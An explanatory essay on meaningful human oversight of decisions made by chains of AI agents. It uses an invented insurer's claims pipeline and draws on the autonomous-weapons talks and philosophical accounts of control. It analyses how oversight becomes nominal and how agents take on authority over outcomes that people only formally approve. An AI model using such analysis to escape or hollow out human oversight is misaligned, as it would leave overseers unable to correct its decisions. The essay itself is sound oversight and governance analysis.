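# Meaningful human oversight of decisions made through chains of AI agents

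## The chain of agents and the person who oversees it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means a person monitors an automated system and can correct or stop it. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and companies that sell AI agents routinely recommend it to their customers. An AI agent is a model that plans, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats until a task is done. Some organisations now connect agents in a chain, in which each agent works on what an earlier one produced or requested. The person nominally in charge may then see the work only at the last step, after earlier agents have determined the outcome.

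Long before there were AI agents, the debate over autonomous weapons produced the demand for *meaningful human control*, which requires a person's control to be substantive and not nominal. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces today's "human in the loop" to three older roles. Aviation had an operator who prevents unintended harm, the weapons debate had a person who authorises consequential actions, and machine learning had people whose feedback trains the model. Whoever supervises an agent today tends to take on all three roles, and is often also the user who wants the task finished.

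### One claim and five agents

An invented insurer makes the parts of a chain easier to see. Neither the company nor any of its figures is real.

A policyholder files a claim for water damage after a pipe under the kitchen sink dripped for an hour, then burst and flooded the floor. The claim goes to the *orchestrator*, the agent that splits a task into parts and assigns them to other agents, called *sub-agents*. In this case there are four sub-agents. The extraction agent reads the form, the photographs and the plumber's invoice and records the facts. The assessment agent compares those facts with the policy and works out whether the policyholder is entitled to money. The summary agent writes a short account of the case, and the payment agent pays or refuses the claim. A *handoff* is a point where one agent passes instructions or results to the next. The insurer is the *principal*, the organisation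 that all five agents act for.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes delegating a task from merely splitting it up, because whoever delegates also assigns authority and responsibility. When the orchestrator gives the entitlement question to the assessment agent, that agent gains the authority to answer it, and the later agents are not instructed to ask it again.

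The agents also differ from ordinary claims software. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain that the repeating loop of planning, acting and observing lets an agent try different strategies and change course when one fails. That flexibility is the reason to use an agent, but it also means nobody can list beforehand every sequence of steps the agent might take, so testing before launch cannot replace supervision afterwards.

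The insurer handles 1,000 claims a day. Of these, 20 contain a material error, meaning one that changes whether the insurer pays or how much. Two people review the agents' work.

| Invented insurer, per day | Figure |
|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 |
| Claims with a material error | 20 (2%) |
| Human reviewers | 2, with 6 hours of review time each |
| Total review time | 720 minutes |
| Time for one careful review | 4 minutes |
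| Careful reviews the two can complete | 180 (18% of claims) |

Allianz has run a real chain of much the same shape, called Project Nemo, since July 2025. It handles Australian claims for food that spoils in a power cut, usually for less than 500 Australian dollars. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven agents. A planner starts the work and a cyber agent guards the data. Others check the coverage, the weather and signs of fraud, and a payout agent sets the amount. An audit agent then summarizes all the agents' decisions for a person, who makes the payment decision. The process takes under five minutes from filing to that final review.

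Allianz's use of human review varies. According to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, potential rejections in the Australian system go to experienced claims handlers, while 49.7% of German pet insurance claims in 2025 were processed with no person involved. Both accounts give processing times, but neither reports how often the Australian claims handlers overrule the agents, which would show whether they do more than formally approve the agents' decisions.

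Chains like this were still uncommon in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that few had deliberately connected agents across business functions. The main exception was coding, where commercial tools already start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Some customer-facing systems also pass a query from a router agent to a specialist, usually with only one agent active at a time.

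### In the loop, on the loop, in command

People usually describe a person's place in an automated process in terms of a loop. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds this vocabulary in a 1965 review for NASA, which sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. By 2012 Human Rights Watch was using three categories for weapons. A weapon with a human *in* the loop could select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human *on* the loop, it acted under the supervision of an operator who could override it. With the human *out of* the loop, it needed no human input.

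In civilian policy, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* keeps the first two terms, human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop, and adds human-in-command. A person in command oversees the system's activity as a whole and decides when and how to use it. According to a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons, this includes deciding not to use the system in a particular situation and setting how much discretion people keep while it runs.

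At the invented insurer, a reviewer in the loop approves each payment or refusal before it goes out. A reviewer on the loop watches cases go by and can halt one. The claims director, who is in command, might let the agents handle water damage but not injuries and cap what they may pay. The positions differ in what happens if the person does nothing all day. Claims wait if a reviewer in the loop must approve them, but the letters still go out if the reviewer is on the loop. If only the director oversees the agents, they carry on within the limits the director has already set.

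Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define two roles a person can have in a decision process. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default, but they can prevent, modify or override them. A well-known scale of automation treats these roles as adjacent levels. At level five the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six it allows the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between the two levels, because at level six the computer acts even if the person doesn't respond.

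They treat setting limits in advance as a form of being on the loop, which they call anticipatory, provided the person can inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits. A choice that nobody can revisit is simply part of the design. A director who capped payments in January and has not checked the system since is in command only in a weak sense.

None of these positions guarantees much by itself. A reviewer who must approve every claim, but clicks "approve" without judging any of them, is in the loop but does not provide oversight. Oversight can also come too late. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), an agent that asks a person only after taking an irreversible step has notified that person but has not given them control. Almost all the industry interviewees in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described a human in the loop as today's default,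 and many expected a shift to the on-the-loop position as confidence in the systems grows. These distinctions will matter more if that shift happens.

Another weakness of the labels, which chains make worse, is that they depend on where someone draws the loop. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, gives the example of a driver using adaptive cruise control. The driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping a set distance from the car ahead, even though the driver does the same things in both cases. DiNapoli concludes that the Defense Department should stop evaluating AI in these terms and instead ask how far people keep meaningful control. Baum and Laux see the same dependence but keep the terms, provided the speaker specifies the process.

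For a chain, specifying the process is the more useful remedy. Suppose a reviewer at the insurer signs off every payment and refusal, and so is in the loop for the payment agent's work. The extraction and assessment agents finished earlier, with nobody approving or watching. The reviewer's role in overseeing them depends on whether the sign-off includes a real chance to find and undo their mistakes. If the insurer reports only "a human in the loop", it omits the important information about which agents' work that person can stop.

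### Control and oversight

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) complain that regulators and standards bodies use "control" and "oversight" almost interchangeably, and they propose separating the two. Control is operational, and people exercise it before or while the system runs to prevent failures. Oversight takes place after the fact, or at the level of policy and governance, to detect failures, repair them or give someone a reason to avoid the next one.

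At the insurer, the payment cap and a reviewer's power to hold a refusal letter before it leaves are forms of control. A monthly audit of closed claims and an appeals desk for customers who think the agents got it wrong are forms of oversight. The two depend on each other. Manheim and Homewood point out that oversight can prevent a failure only by triggering some control, so a reviewer who spots a bad refusal on a live screen can't stop it without a means of holding the letter. After a failure, the remedy depends on whether anyone can reverse the result. Banks can often undo a fraudulent transaction even when they catch it late, but a wrongful refusal is harder to repair if the policyholder accepts it and never appeals.

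The line between control and oversight is not always clear. Manheim and Homewood classify live monitoring as "active oversight", though it happens during operation, and they accept that the classification can depend on where management draws the system's boundary. In their example, a human quality inspector on a factory line can be seen either as overseeing an automated line from outside or as part of a single system with a human in the loop. Manheim and Homewood also count limits set in advance as control, while Baum and Laux treat them as a kind of corrective involvement that may amount to oversight.

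Official usage is broader than either scheme. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), defines human oversight as a person's active involvement in monitoring a system, evaluating its decisions and intervening if necessary. This definition includes activities on both sides of Manheim and Homewood's distinction. Their distinction is still useful because it exposes a common substitution, in which a company promises control that would stop errors but delivers an audit that only counts them.

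### What a chain changes for the overseer

Supervising one AI agent is difficult, and supervising a chain of them is harder. A chain produces more work to review, scatters the record of that work, and lets instructions change as they pass from one agent to the next.

Volume is the easiest to quantify. If the two reviewers divided their 720 minutes equally among all 1,000 claims, each claim would get about 43 seconds. Careful review of every claim would take 4,000 minutes a day and a staff of twelve. If the reviewers instead chose 180 claims at random and made no mistakes, they would find 3.6 of the 20 errors on average. These figures count one item per claim, but each claim in the chain produces at least four outputs, one from each sub-agent. Checking those 4,000 outputs separately would leave less than 11 seconds for each, even without allowing for the limits of human attention. Checking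 outputs is also not enough to understand an agent properly. For that, Mitchell and colleagues write, an overseer would have to follow its reasoning traces, the tools it selects, the inputs it gives them, its plans and its exchanges with other components.

Reid and colleagues observe that when a task involves several agents, no single record may contain all the reasoning behind a decision. At the insurer, the extraction agent's log contains the passages it took from the plumber's invoice, and the assessment agent's log contains the policy clause it applied. To find out why the policyholder was refused, a reviewer has to open both logs and work out how one step led to the other. Good record-keeping makes this possible, but it still takes someone's time. Sometimes there may be no single faulty step to find, because the harm came from several actions that were each reasonable.

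Instructions and facts can also change meaning at each handoff. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes on an accurate plain-text request that omits the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumptions and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. They propose a structured handoff, a form with fixed fields, so that an empty field stops the booking until someone fills it in. They also cite work by Cemri and colleagues in which roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents.

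How much this matters depends on the design. In many of the tightly limited systems that Reid and colleagues encountered, the router agent passes on the entire original request, which makes misunderstanding unlikely. The danger grows when each agent receives only the previous agent's version of it, and when the chain gets longer. Tomašev and colleagues borrow a term from organisational theory, the "zone of indifference", for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. Current agents comply with nearly anything that does not trigger a safety rule, so a small mismatch with the user's intent can pass down the chain unquestioned.

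In the water-damage claim, one small error could lead to a refusal. The policyholder wrote that the pipe dripped for an hour and then burst. Suppose the extraction agent enters "dripping pipe" as the cause. The assessment agent reads that as a gradual leak, which the policy excludes. The summary agent writes that a gradual leak caused the loss and that the exclusion applies, and the payment agent prepares a refusal. A structured form would not have caught the mistake, because no field was empty. By the second handoff, the file no longer mentions the burst, and a reviewer who sees only the summary will find a familiar exclusion and a refusal that follows from it.

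## What the human is there to contribute

The reviewer who signs the water-damage refusal might be there to catch errors, to answer for the decision, or to make sure that a person has considered the policyholder's case. These jobs require different information, and some of them belong earlier in the chain or above it. The insurer therefore has to decide what the reviewer is meant to do before deciding where to place them. Diplomats, soldiers and philosophers have debated the same question since 2013 with regard to weapons that select their own targets.

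### Control or judgment

The phrase *meaningful human control* comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article that obliges states to review new weapons. In 2013 British ministers were promising that weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36 replied that the promise meant little until the government explained what it counted as control, and called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. In a memorandum for diplomats later that year, it set out some of what this control requires. The people responsible for an attack need to know about the target area, the weapon's likely effects and why a particular object came up as a target. A person must start the attack by a positive action, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

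In a 2016 paper for Article 36, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the word "meaningful" with two cases. Nearly everyone rejects a machine that applies force with no human control. But a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not have substantive control either. A claims reviewer who confirms refusals based on a short summary is in much the same position.

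Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre wrote a primer on the phrase in 2015 for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They identified three components. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons. Second, they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. Third, the weapon's design and testing, along with the operators' training, make effective control possible. On this account, people exercise much of their control long before an attack, through design, testing and training. Horowitz and Scharre also warned against a standard that ordinary weapons would fail. Bomber crews in the Second World War often had little idea where their bombs would land, and some homing missiles cannot be recalled after launch. They advised starting from the control people have over existing weapons.

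The US Defense Department uses the word "judgment" instead. Its Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires the department to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Scharre led the working group that drafted the original. The wording may soon change, because President Trump ordered an update in June 2026. Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026) reports that he gave the Pentagon 90 days. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) adds that the Pentagon had not released a new version by late September, so the 2023 text was still in force then.

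Each side gains something from its wording. If nobody could stop a weapon, or nobody understood why it chose a target, it fails a requirement of control, and campaigners have grounds to call it illegal. A requirement of judgment is easier to reconcile with weapons that American forces already rely on. A ship's defensive guns can fire at incoming missiles faster than a sailor could approve each shot, yet the commander exercised judgment in switching them on. In a 2018 working paper, the US delegation to the treaty talks explained that the appropriate level of judgment varies with the weapon, the kind of warfare and the function within a single weapon. This flexibility makes it hard to describe a weapon that would break the rule. At the insurer, the claims director exercises judgment by letting the agents handle water damage, but only someone who can hold back a letter has control over what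 happens to this policyholder.

### The wording in Geneva

Both vocabularies were used in the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* says its members first agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in 2013. Ten years later they told a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the Netherlands chaired the group and kept revising a draft known as the rolling text. In September 2025, 42 countries accepted the draft as a basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did.

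The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) combined the rival terms in one phrase, calling for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful. Under the measures it listed, a human must assess the legal obligations within a responsible chain of command. The people responsible must be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The weapon must not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, and either someone must be able to deactivate it in time or it must be able to destroy or disable itself. Separately, the draft asked states to reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough independent checking.

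None of these measures requires a person to approve every attack. They look more like a claims director's limits than a reviewer's sign-off, though they also include a legal assessment and a working off switch.

*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21, describes a useful distinction that Pakistan's delegation had proposed between judgment and control. Judgment means answering questions such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Control means being able to act on the answer by starting an attack, halting it or changing its target. A person can have either without the other. For example, an insurance reviewer who recognises a wrongful refusal but cannot hold the letter has judgment without control. If the reviewer can hold any letter but sees only the summary agent's account, they have control but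 very little to base a judgment on.

The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, after deleting much of the detail. IANS, citing The Washington Post, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day. They removed the requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, and a provision that humans review targets identified by AI before an attack. Hankyoreh 21 compared the final report with the June 2026 draft and found other deletions, including the limit on the number of autonomous engagements and the rule against changing targets or mission parameters without a person's approval.

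Among the delegations that wanted cuts, Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as "explainability" and "traceability" were unclear, and Turkey argued that nobody can demand absolute predictability from a system that learns. Pakistan answered that it wanted systems to be predictable, but not absolutely so. One clause would have banned a weapon's use if nobody could anticipate and limit its effects as humanitarian law requires. Israel said that the law requires a reasonable effort to estimate harm from the available information, and that use can be lawful even if the weapon's effects were not foreseen. The United States called the clause redundant. Austria replied that it had long been in the draft without objection and only restated existing law.

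The loss of predictability weakens human control. A commander who decides when and where to launch a weapon, but cannot foresee roughly what it will do, has decided very little. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the testing and predictability requirements essential to making human control meaningful in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

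Some delegations wanted to change "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Portugal and Pakistan were among those who objected, because the new order could be read as allowing a machine to exercise control by itself. Hankyoreh 21 lists human control among the things the United States and others removed, while IANS reports that the final document still requires human control and judgement. Both accounts could be true if the new word order was adopted.

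Governments then had to decide at the treaty's Review Conference in November 2026 whether to turn the experts' work into law. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch had judged the September report a sufficient foundation despite the cuts. The United States wanted five years to develop non-binding guidelines, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* (2026).

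These positions stem from a disagreement about existing law. Russia and the United States argue that it already covers autonomous weapons. Other states see a gap in accountability, according to a Reuters interview with the experts' chair, carried by ThePrint, because humanitarian law binds states and individuals but not machines. They doubt that anyone would clearly have broken a rule if a weapon struck a target that no individual chose or foresaw.

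The conference ended in the early hours of Saturday 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, describes how the text was weakened. A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol, but by about two in the morning the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force left open. Russia still refused, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone. The Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) confirms that states made no commitment to binding rules, and notes that any single country can block an agreement under the consensus rule. The UN's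 disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, nevertheless called the outcome a "significant achievement".

After thirteen years, the states in these talks broadly accept that people must exercise some judgment and control over autonomous weapons, but no binding text defines it. Campaigners still use the older phrase. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during the conference, the ICRC again urged states to preserve "meaningful human control".

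### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have tried to supply the definition that diplomats could not agree on. The best-known attempt is a 2018 paper by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. They build on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are morally responsible for an action if it comes from a process in them that responds to reasons and is properly their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea to whole systems of people, machines and organisations, and argue that such a system is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions.

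*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation where it operates. It must do so however many devices, programs and organisational layers separate those people from the final effect, and its designers must be able to demonstrate that it does.

*Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may rightly blame them for those effects because of their role.

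Tracking depends on what would have happened if the facts had been different. Suppose the invented insurer excludes gradual leaks because an owner who ignores a drip for months should bear the cost. A chain that tracks this reason will refuse an owner who neglected a leak and pay one whose pipe burst after dripping for an hour. The chain in the water-damage claim cannot distinguish the two, because the entry "dripping pipe" is the same whether the pipe dripped for an hour or for half a year. The chain as a whole therefore fails the tracking condition, even though every later agent responds correctly to what it receives.

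It is hard to settle whose reasons count. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later arranged the possible reasons on a scale from an operator's immediate intentions to a society's general norms. An insurer's managers may want lower costs, and a chain that refuses every doubtful claim responds to that reason. The word "moral" in the definition is supposed to exclude such cases, but somebody still has to write down which reasons the chain should follow and which take priority. For an insurer, the obvious starting points are the policy's terms and the customer's legal rights.

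The reviewer who signs the refusal is a poor candidate for meeting the tracing condition. The reviewer expects complaints from customers, but may not know that the extraction agent reduces the cause of a loss to a phrase. The engineer who built that agent knows this, but may never have imagined that a refused policyholder could blame them. Their combined knowledge does not meet the condition, because one person must have both kinds of understanding. The claims director could meet it by learning how the chain handles a claim and accepting responsibility for defending its refusals. A director who could easily have found out but never bothered also counts, because being in a position to understand is enough. That seems right for assigning blame, but it gives little assurance that anyone controls the chain's decisions.

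Neither condition requires a person to look at each claim. A well-built chain could track the right reasons overnight with nobody in the office, and its decisions could be traced to a director who was asleep when they were made. Article 36, the campaign that made the phrase famous, asked for control over individual attacks, so the philosophical account is more permissive on this point. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the person's involvement is supposed to achieve.

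### Four purposes, four places

In a 2023 paper, the philosopher Jovana Davidovic complained that people who call for meaningful human control seldom state its purpose, although the purpose should determine how an organisation arranges that control. Four purposes recur in the debate: safety, responsibility, dignity and stable institutions.

If the person is there for safety, the insurer's two reviewers are worth having only to the extent that they stop the day's 20 material errors. If software stopped more of them at the same cost, it would be the better choice on safety grounds. A person serving this purpose should work close to where errors arise, with the source material at hand, and before any irreversible step. For the water-damage claim, that means comparing the policyholder's form with the extraction agent's entry.

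Even accurate software cannot take over responsibility. The December 2025 GGE on LAWS draft says that states and individuals remain accountable for their decisions "since responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) adds that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control, and that users' functional understanding of a system is a key part of that control. For this purpose, the human belongs where someone decides to use the chain, sets its limits and can withdraw it. At the insurer, that is the director's office. A reviewer can share the responsibility, but only so far as they had the information and the authority to decide otherwise. Blaming a reviewer who had neither would leave the insurer with nobody who could fairly answer for the refusal.

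According to the argument from dignity, letting a machine decide to kill someone wrongs that person even if the machine never makes a mistake, because nobody has recognised them as a human being before taking their life. The UN and the Red Cross appealed to something like this in August 2026 when they warned that the world is "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (quoted in The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but its working paper relies less on dignity than on the risk that such weapons could easily strike civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

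Respecting people's dignity requires a human to consider each individual whom a decision would seriously harm, before the harm occurs. An audit of a random sample cannot provide this for the people outside the sample. Reviewers can skip claims paid in full, which limits their work, because those policyholders have no such complaint. If the agents refused no more than 180 claims a day, the two reviewers could spend four minutes reading each refused customer's own account. Allianz's practice of sending potential rejections in Australia to experienced handlers fits this pattern, whatever its reasons.

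Stable institutions depend on people more for what they do over years than for any single decision. Soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, and clerks can report that a rule is producing absurd results. An organisation that replaces them with agents loses those checks, and eventually loses the people who know how to do the work. To keep both, it needs someone above the chain who reviews many cases together, hears the appeals and has the power to suspend the agents. A reviewer who handles one summary at a time may never notice that refusals for gradual leaks doubled in the spring. The organisation also needs enough staff who still assess claims by hand to take over if the agents are suspended.

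An insurer that puts its only human at the final sign-off probably hopes that one person can serve all four purposes. Attaching the policyholder's original form to the summary would help with two of them, because the reviewer might find the error and would know something about the person they are about to refuse. But the reviewer would still not be responsible for a chain that someone else designed, and nobody would see the spring's refusals as a whole.

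### Vagueness, and the move to civilian decisions

Critics have long complained that "meaningful human control" is too vague to apply. States can endorse the phrase while disagreeing about every actual weapon, and the terms "appropriate" and "context-appropriate" are no more precise. It is also unclear what exactly people are supposed to control. The September 2026 report characterises an autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that in a network of sensors and processors, the component that spots a target and the one that validates it may change from one engagement to the next. People may therefore be unable to determine in advance which combination makes up the system. A chain of AI agents raises the same problem when its orchestrator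 picks sub-agents as it goes.

One reply is that law relies on vague standards. "Proportionate" and "reasonable care" were once no clearer than "meaningful human control", and courts and manuals clarified them case by case. This reply is weaker for weapons than for most other areas, because few weapons cases reach a court. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof observed in 2016 that the imprecision of "meaningful human control" had even helped it win support from states with very different views.

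A better reply, from the drafting history, is that at least some of the vagueness comes from states that do not want to commit themselves. The June draft limited the number of engagements and barred a weapon from changing its targets without a person's approval. Neither rule is vague, but both were gone by the end of September. When delegations called "explainability" and "traceability" unclear, the University of Nottingham's representative offered definitions, such as recording and preserving a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that someone can reconstruct them, but the terms were removed anyway. An insurer writing rules for its own staff does not need agreement from Russia or any other state, so it can specify that the reviewer receives the original form, has four minutes and may hold any letter.

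In 2022 Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also made some progress on general criteria by turning tracking and tracing into four properties that engineers can work towards. One is that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. Researchers have not settled how much ability is enough or how reliably a system must respond to the right reasons, and no definition so far gives a numerical threshold for either.

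The other common objection is that a standard made for lethal force does not fit civilian decisions. A death cannot be reversed, but an insurer can pay a wrongly refused claim a month late, with interest. Armies also have a chain of command and humanitarian law that defines what they must judge. A claims department has neither in the same form, although the law does impose other duties on automated decisions outside warfare. Applying the weapons standard could also do harm if it led companies to require human approval where people judge worse than software, or more slowly and no better.

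Much of this is right about the threshold. Requiring a person to make an informed and conscious decision on every insurance payout would be hard to defend when the claim is for a few hundred dollars of spoiled food. The standard's wording allows for this, since "context-appropriate" control can be slight when little is at stake. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also meant their conditions to cover civilian systems, and they discuss self-driving cars alongside weapons.

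The four purposes do not transfer equally well. Responsibility carries over almost unchanged, because a refused customer is entitled to an answer from somebody who can give one. Safety does too, although each error causes a smaller loss and there are far more decisions. Dignity matters most when a decision greatly affects someone's life, as with a disability benefit or a prison term, and hardly at all when the decision is about a freezer of spoiled food. Chains of agents also create the same problem in both fields. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, argues that agents which interpret battlefield data make human judgment ineffective in the parts of the targeting process where they work, much as the extraction agent settled the water-damage claim before any reviewer opened it.

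## Finding the step where the decision is made

The invented insurer's process chart shows the payment agent and the reviewer who signs its letters making the decision, but the phrase "dripping pipe" had already determined the outcome of the water-damage claim. An insurer that wants a person at the step where the decision is made first has to find that step, and the labels on the chart are a poor guide to it.

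### Questions to ask of each step

An auditor can begin by listing what each agent selects, discards, interprets or ranks. In the water-damage claim, the extraction agent selected the drip and discarded the burst, and the assessment agent interpreted what was left. Discarding is easy to overlook because an agent's log may show only what it passed on, so the auditor has to compare each agent's input with its output. Ranking played no part in this refusal, but it can determine which claims a person reads. If an agent picked the 180 claims that the two reviewers have time to read, nobody would read the other 820.

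Next, the auditor asks, for each step, whether a different output would have changed the result. The auditor should consider only outputs that a competent person could have produced from the same input, because otherwise every step would pass. For example, the insurer would have paid if the payment agent had ignored the finding it received, but it would be odd to say that the payment agent decided the claim.

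If the insurer keeps each agent's inputs, it can test this by changing one output and rerunning the later agents. Agents can respond differently to the same input, so a single rerun shows little. Suppose the insurer reruns the water-damage claim 20 times from the "dripping pipe" entry, and then 20 times with each of the changes below. These figures are invented too.

| Agent | What it did | Change for the rerun | Refusals in 20 runs |
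|---|---|---|---|
| None | | No change | 19 |
| Orchestrator | Sent the assessment agent only the extracted facts | Attach the policyholder's form | 4 |
| Extraction | Recorded "dripping pipe" | Record "dripped for an hour, then burst" | 1 |
| Assessment | Read the entry as a gradual leak | Ask how long the pipe dripped | 0 |
| Summary | Reported the leak and the exclusion | Give a fuller account of the same findings | 20 |
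| Payment | Prepared the refusal | No other output fits the finding | Not run |

Correcting the extraction agent's entry removes nearly all the refusals. The assessment agent could have rescued the claim by asking a question, but it did so in only one of the 20 unchanged runs, so in practice the extraction agent's phrase determines the result. The orchestrator made a rescue less likely by leaving out the form. The summary agent could not have helped by writing better, because nothing it received mentioned the burst.

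Finally, the auditor asks whether the reviewer, the last person in the chain, could have noticed the error. That depends on what the reviewer received, what else they could open and how long they had. Here the policyholder's form was in another system, and nothing in the summary gave the reviewer a reason to look for it. If the summary had quoted a plumber's bill for a burst pipe, the contradiction might have prompted a search. Without such a clue, the reviewer's signature added nothing to the decision but made the refusal look as if someone had considered it.

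The auditor needs a sample of both paid and refused claims because the deciding step can differ from one claim to the next, particularly if the orchestrator plans a new sequence each time. One error can also mask another. If the assessment agent would have misread even a correct entry, correcting the extraction agent's output alone doesn't change the decision, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the extraction agent was not at fault. Changing two outputs at once can reveal such cases but requires many more runs.

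### Davidovic's argument about agents

Davidovic reaches a similar test by examining the military "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. The argument concerns agents built on large language models and used for data fusion, which combines drone video, radar, intercepted messages and patrol reports into one picture for a commander. Nobody outside the armed forces knows how widely such agents are used. But the US Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in everything from campaign planning to carrying out strikes, and the department's innovation unit soon afterwards announced a $100 million prize for orchestrators that accept commands in plain language.

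The argument starts from four features that make these agents useful:

- *Initiative.* An agent that is unsure about a target can task another sensor without asking anyone. It also has a say in when to ask, because even a written rule about consulting a person has to pass through the language model's interpretation.
- *Interpretation.* The agent reconciles sources that conflict, such as a drone feed showing four vehicles and a patrol report of "a small convoy", and it may treat the discrepancy itself as significant.
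- *Goal-directedness.* Given an order to keep control of the air over a sector, the agent breaks it into smaller goals and reorders them when a new radar track appears.
- *Dynamic memory.* If a similar radar pattern once preceded an ambush, the agent may rate the present threat higher. Two situations that look identical to a human observer can therefore lead to different results, and the observer cannot easily tell whether the agent had better information or made a mistake.

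Davidovic then argues that each feature moves authority from people to the agent. Some of that authority is normative, the right and power to make morally and legally significant choices. The rest is epistemic, by which Davidovic means the right and duty to form the beliefs on which such choices depend. A commander still gives the order, but the agent determines what the order requires from hour to hour and which evidence counts.

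The argument then requires a minimum standard for human judgment that people can accept whether they care about safety, responsibility, dignity or stable institutions. Davidovic proposes that a person's judgment must be a key part of the explanation and justification of the outcome. "Explanation" in this ordinary sense means the factors someone would mention first if asked why the outcome occurred. A judgment that was merely a necessary cause does not meet this standard, so the insurer's auditor needs to know more than that a reviewer had to sign.

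How the data was combined and analysed explains much of why a strike hit one target and not another. If agents did that work on their own initiative and by their own interpretation, human judgment no longer explains the choice. Davidovic concludes that using such agents for data fusion in lethal operations is incompatible with the human judgment and control that diplomats have been demanding, even if a person approves every target.

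This conclusion depends heavily on the minimum standard. Someone who wants a human in the kill chain only for safety could reject it, since Davidovic does not show that the agents would make more mistakes than people. The standard is more persuasive if the human is there so that someone is responsible for the decision.

### Three objections

Davidovic agrees that a person need not decide at every step, but argues that judgment can be too far from the outcome to serve its purposes. This is a reply to the objection that people already exercise judgment when they develop and test an agent. Once an agent has turned an order into its own sub-goals and revised them from memory, neither the developer's intentions nor the commander's explain what happened.

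This argument is convincing for the choice of an individual target. An engineer who approved the system last year cannot say why it singled out a particular truck today. The argument is less convincing for limits that the agent cannot reinterpret. If ordinary software confines a weapon to a stretch of open sea, the decision to set that boundary explains why the weapon hit no houses. Davidovic allows for this by recommending that some parts of the orchestration not be left to the language model to interpret. At the insurer, a fixed payment cap explains why no agent paid out a million dollars, but it does not explain a refusal.

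Another objection appeals to human oversight while the agents are running. Davidovic accepts that true oversight would satisfy at least some of those who insist on human judgment. But agents process too much, too quickly and too unpredictably for a person to follow, so the overseer would need another AI tool, which would also have to interpret the data. The person would then be judging whether the agents perform as expected, not whether a target is lawful. Davidovic leaves open whether that could be enough.

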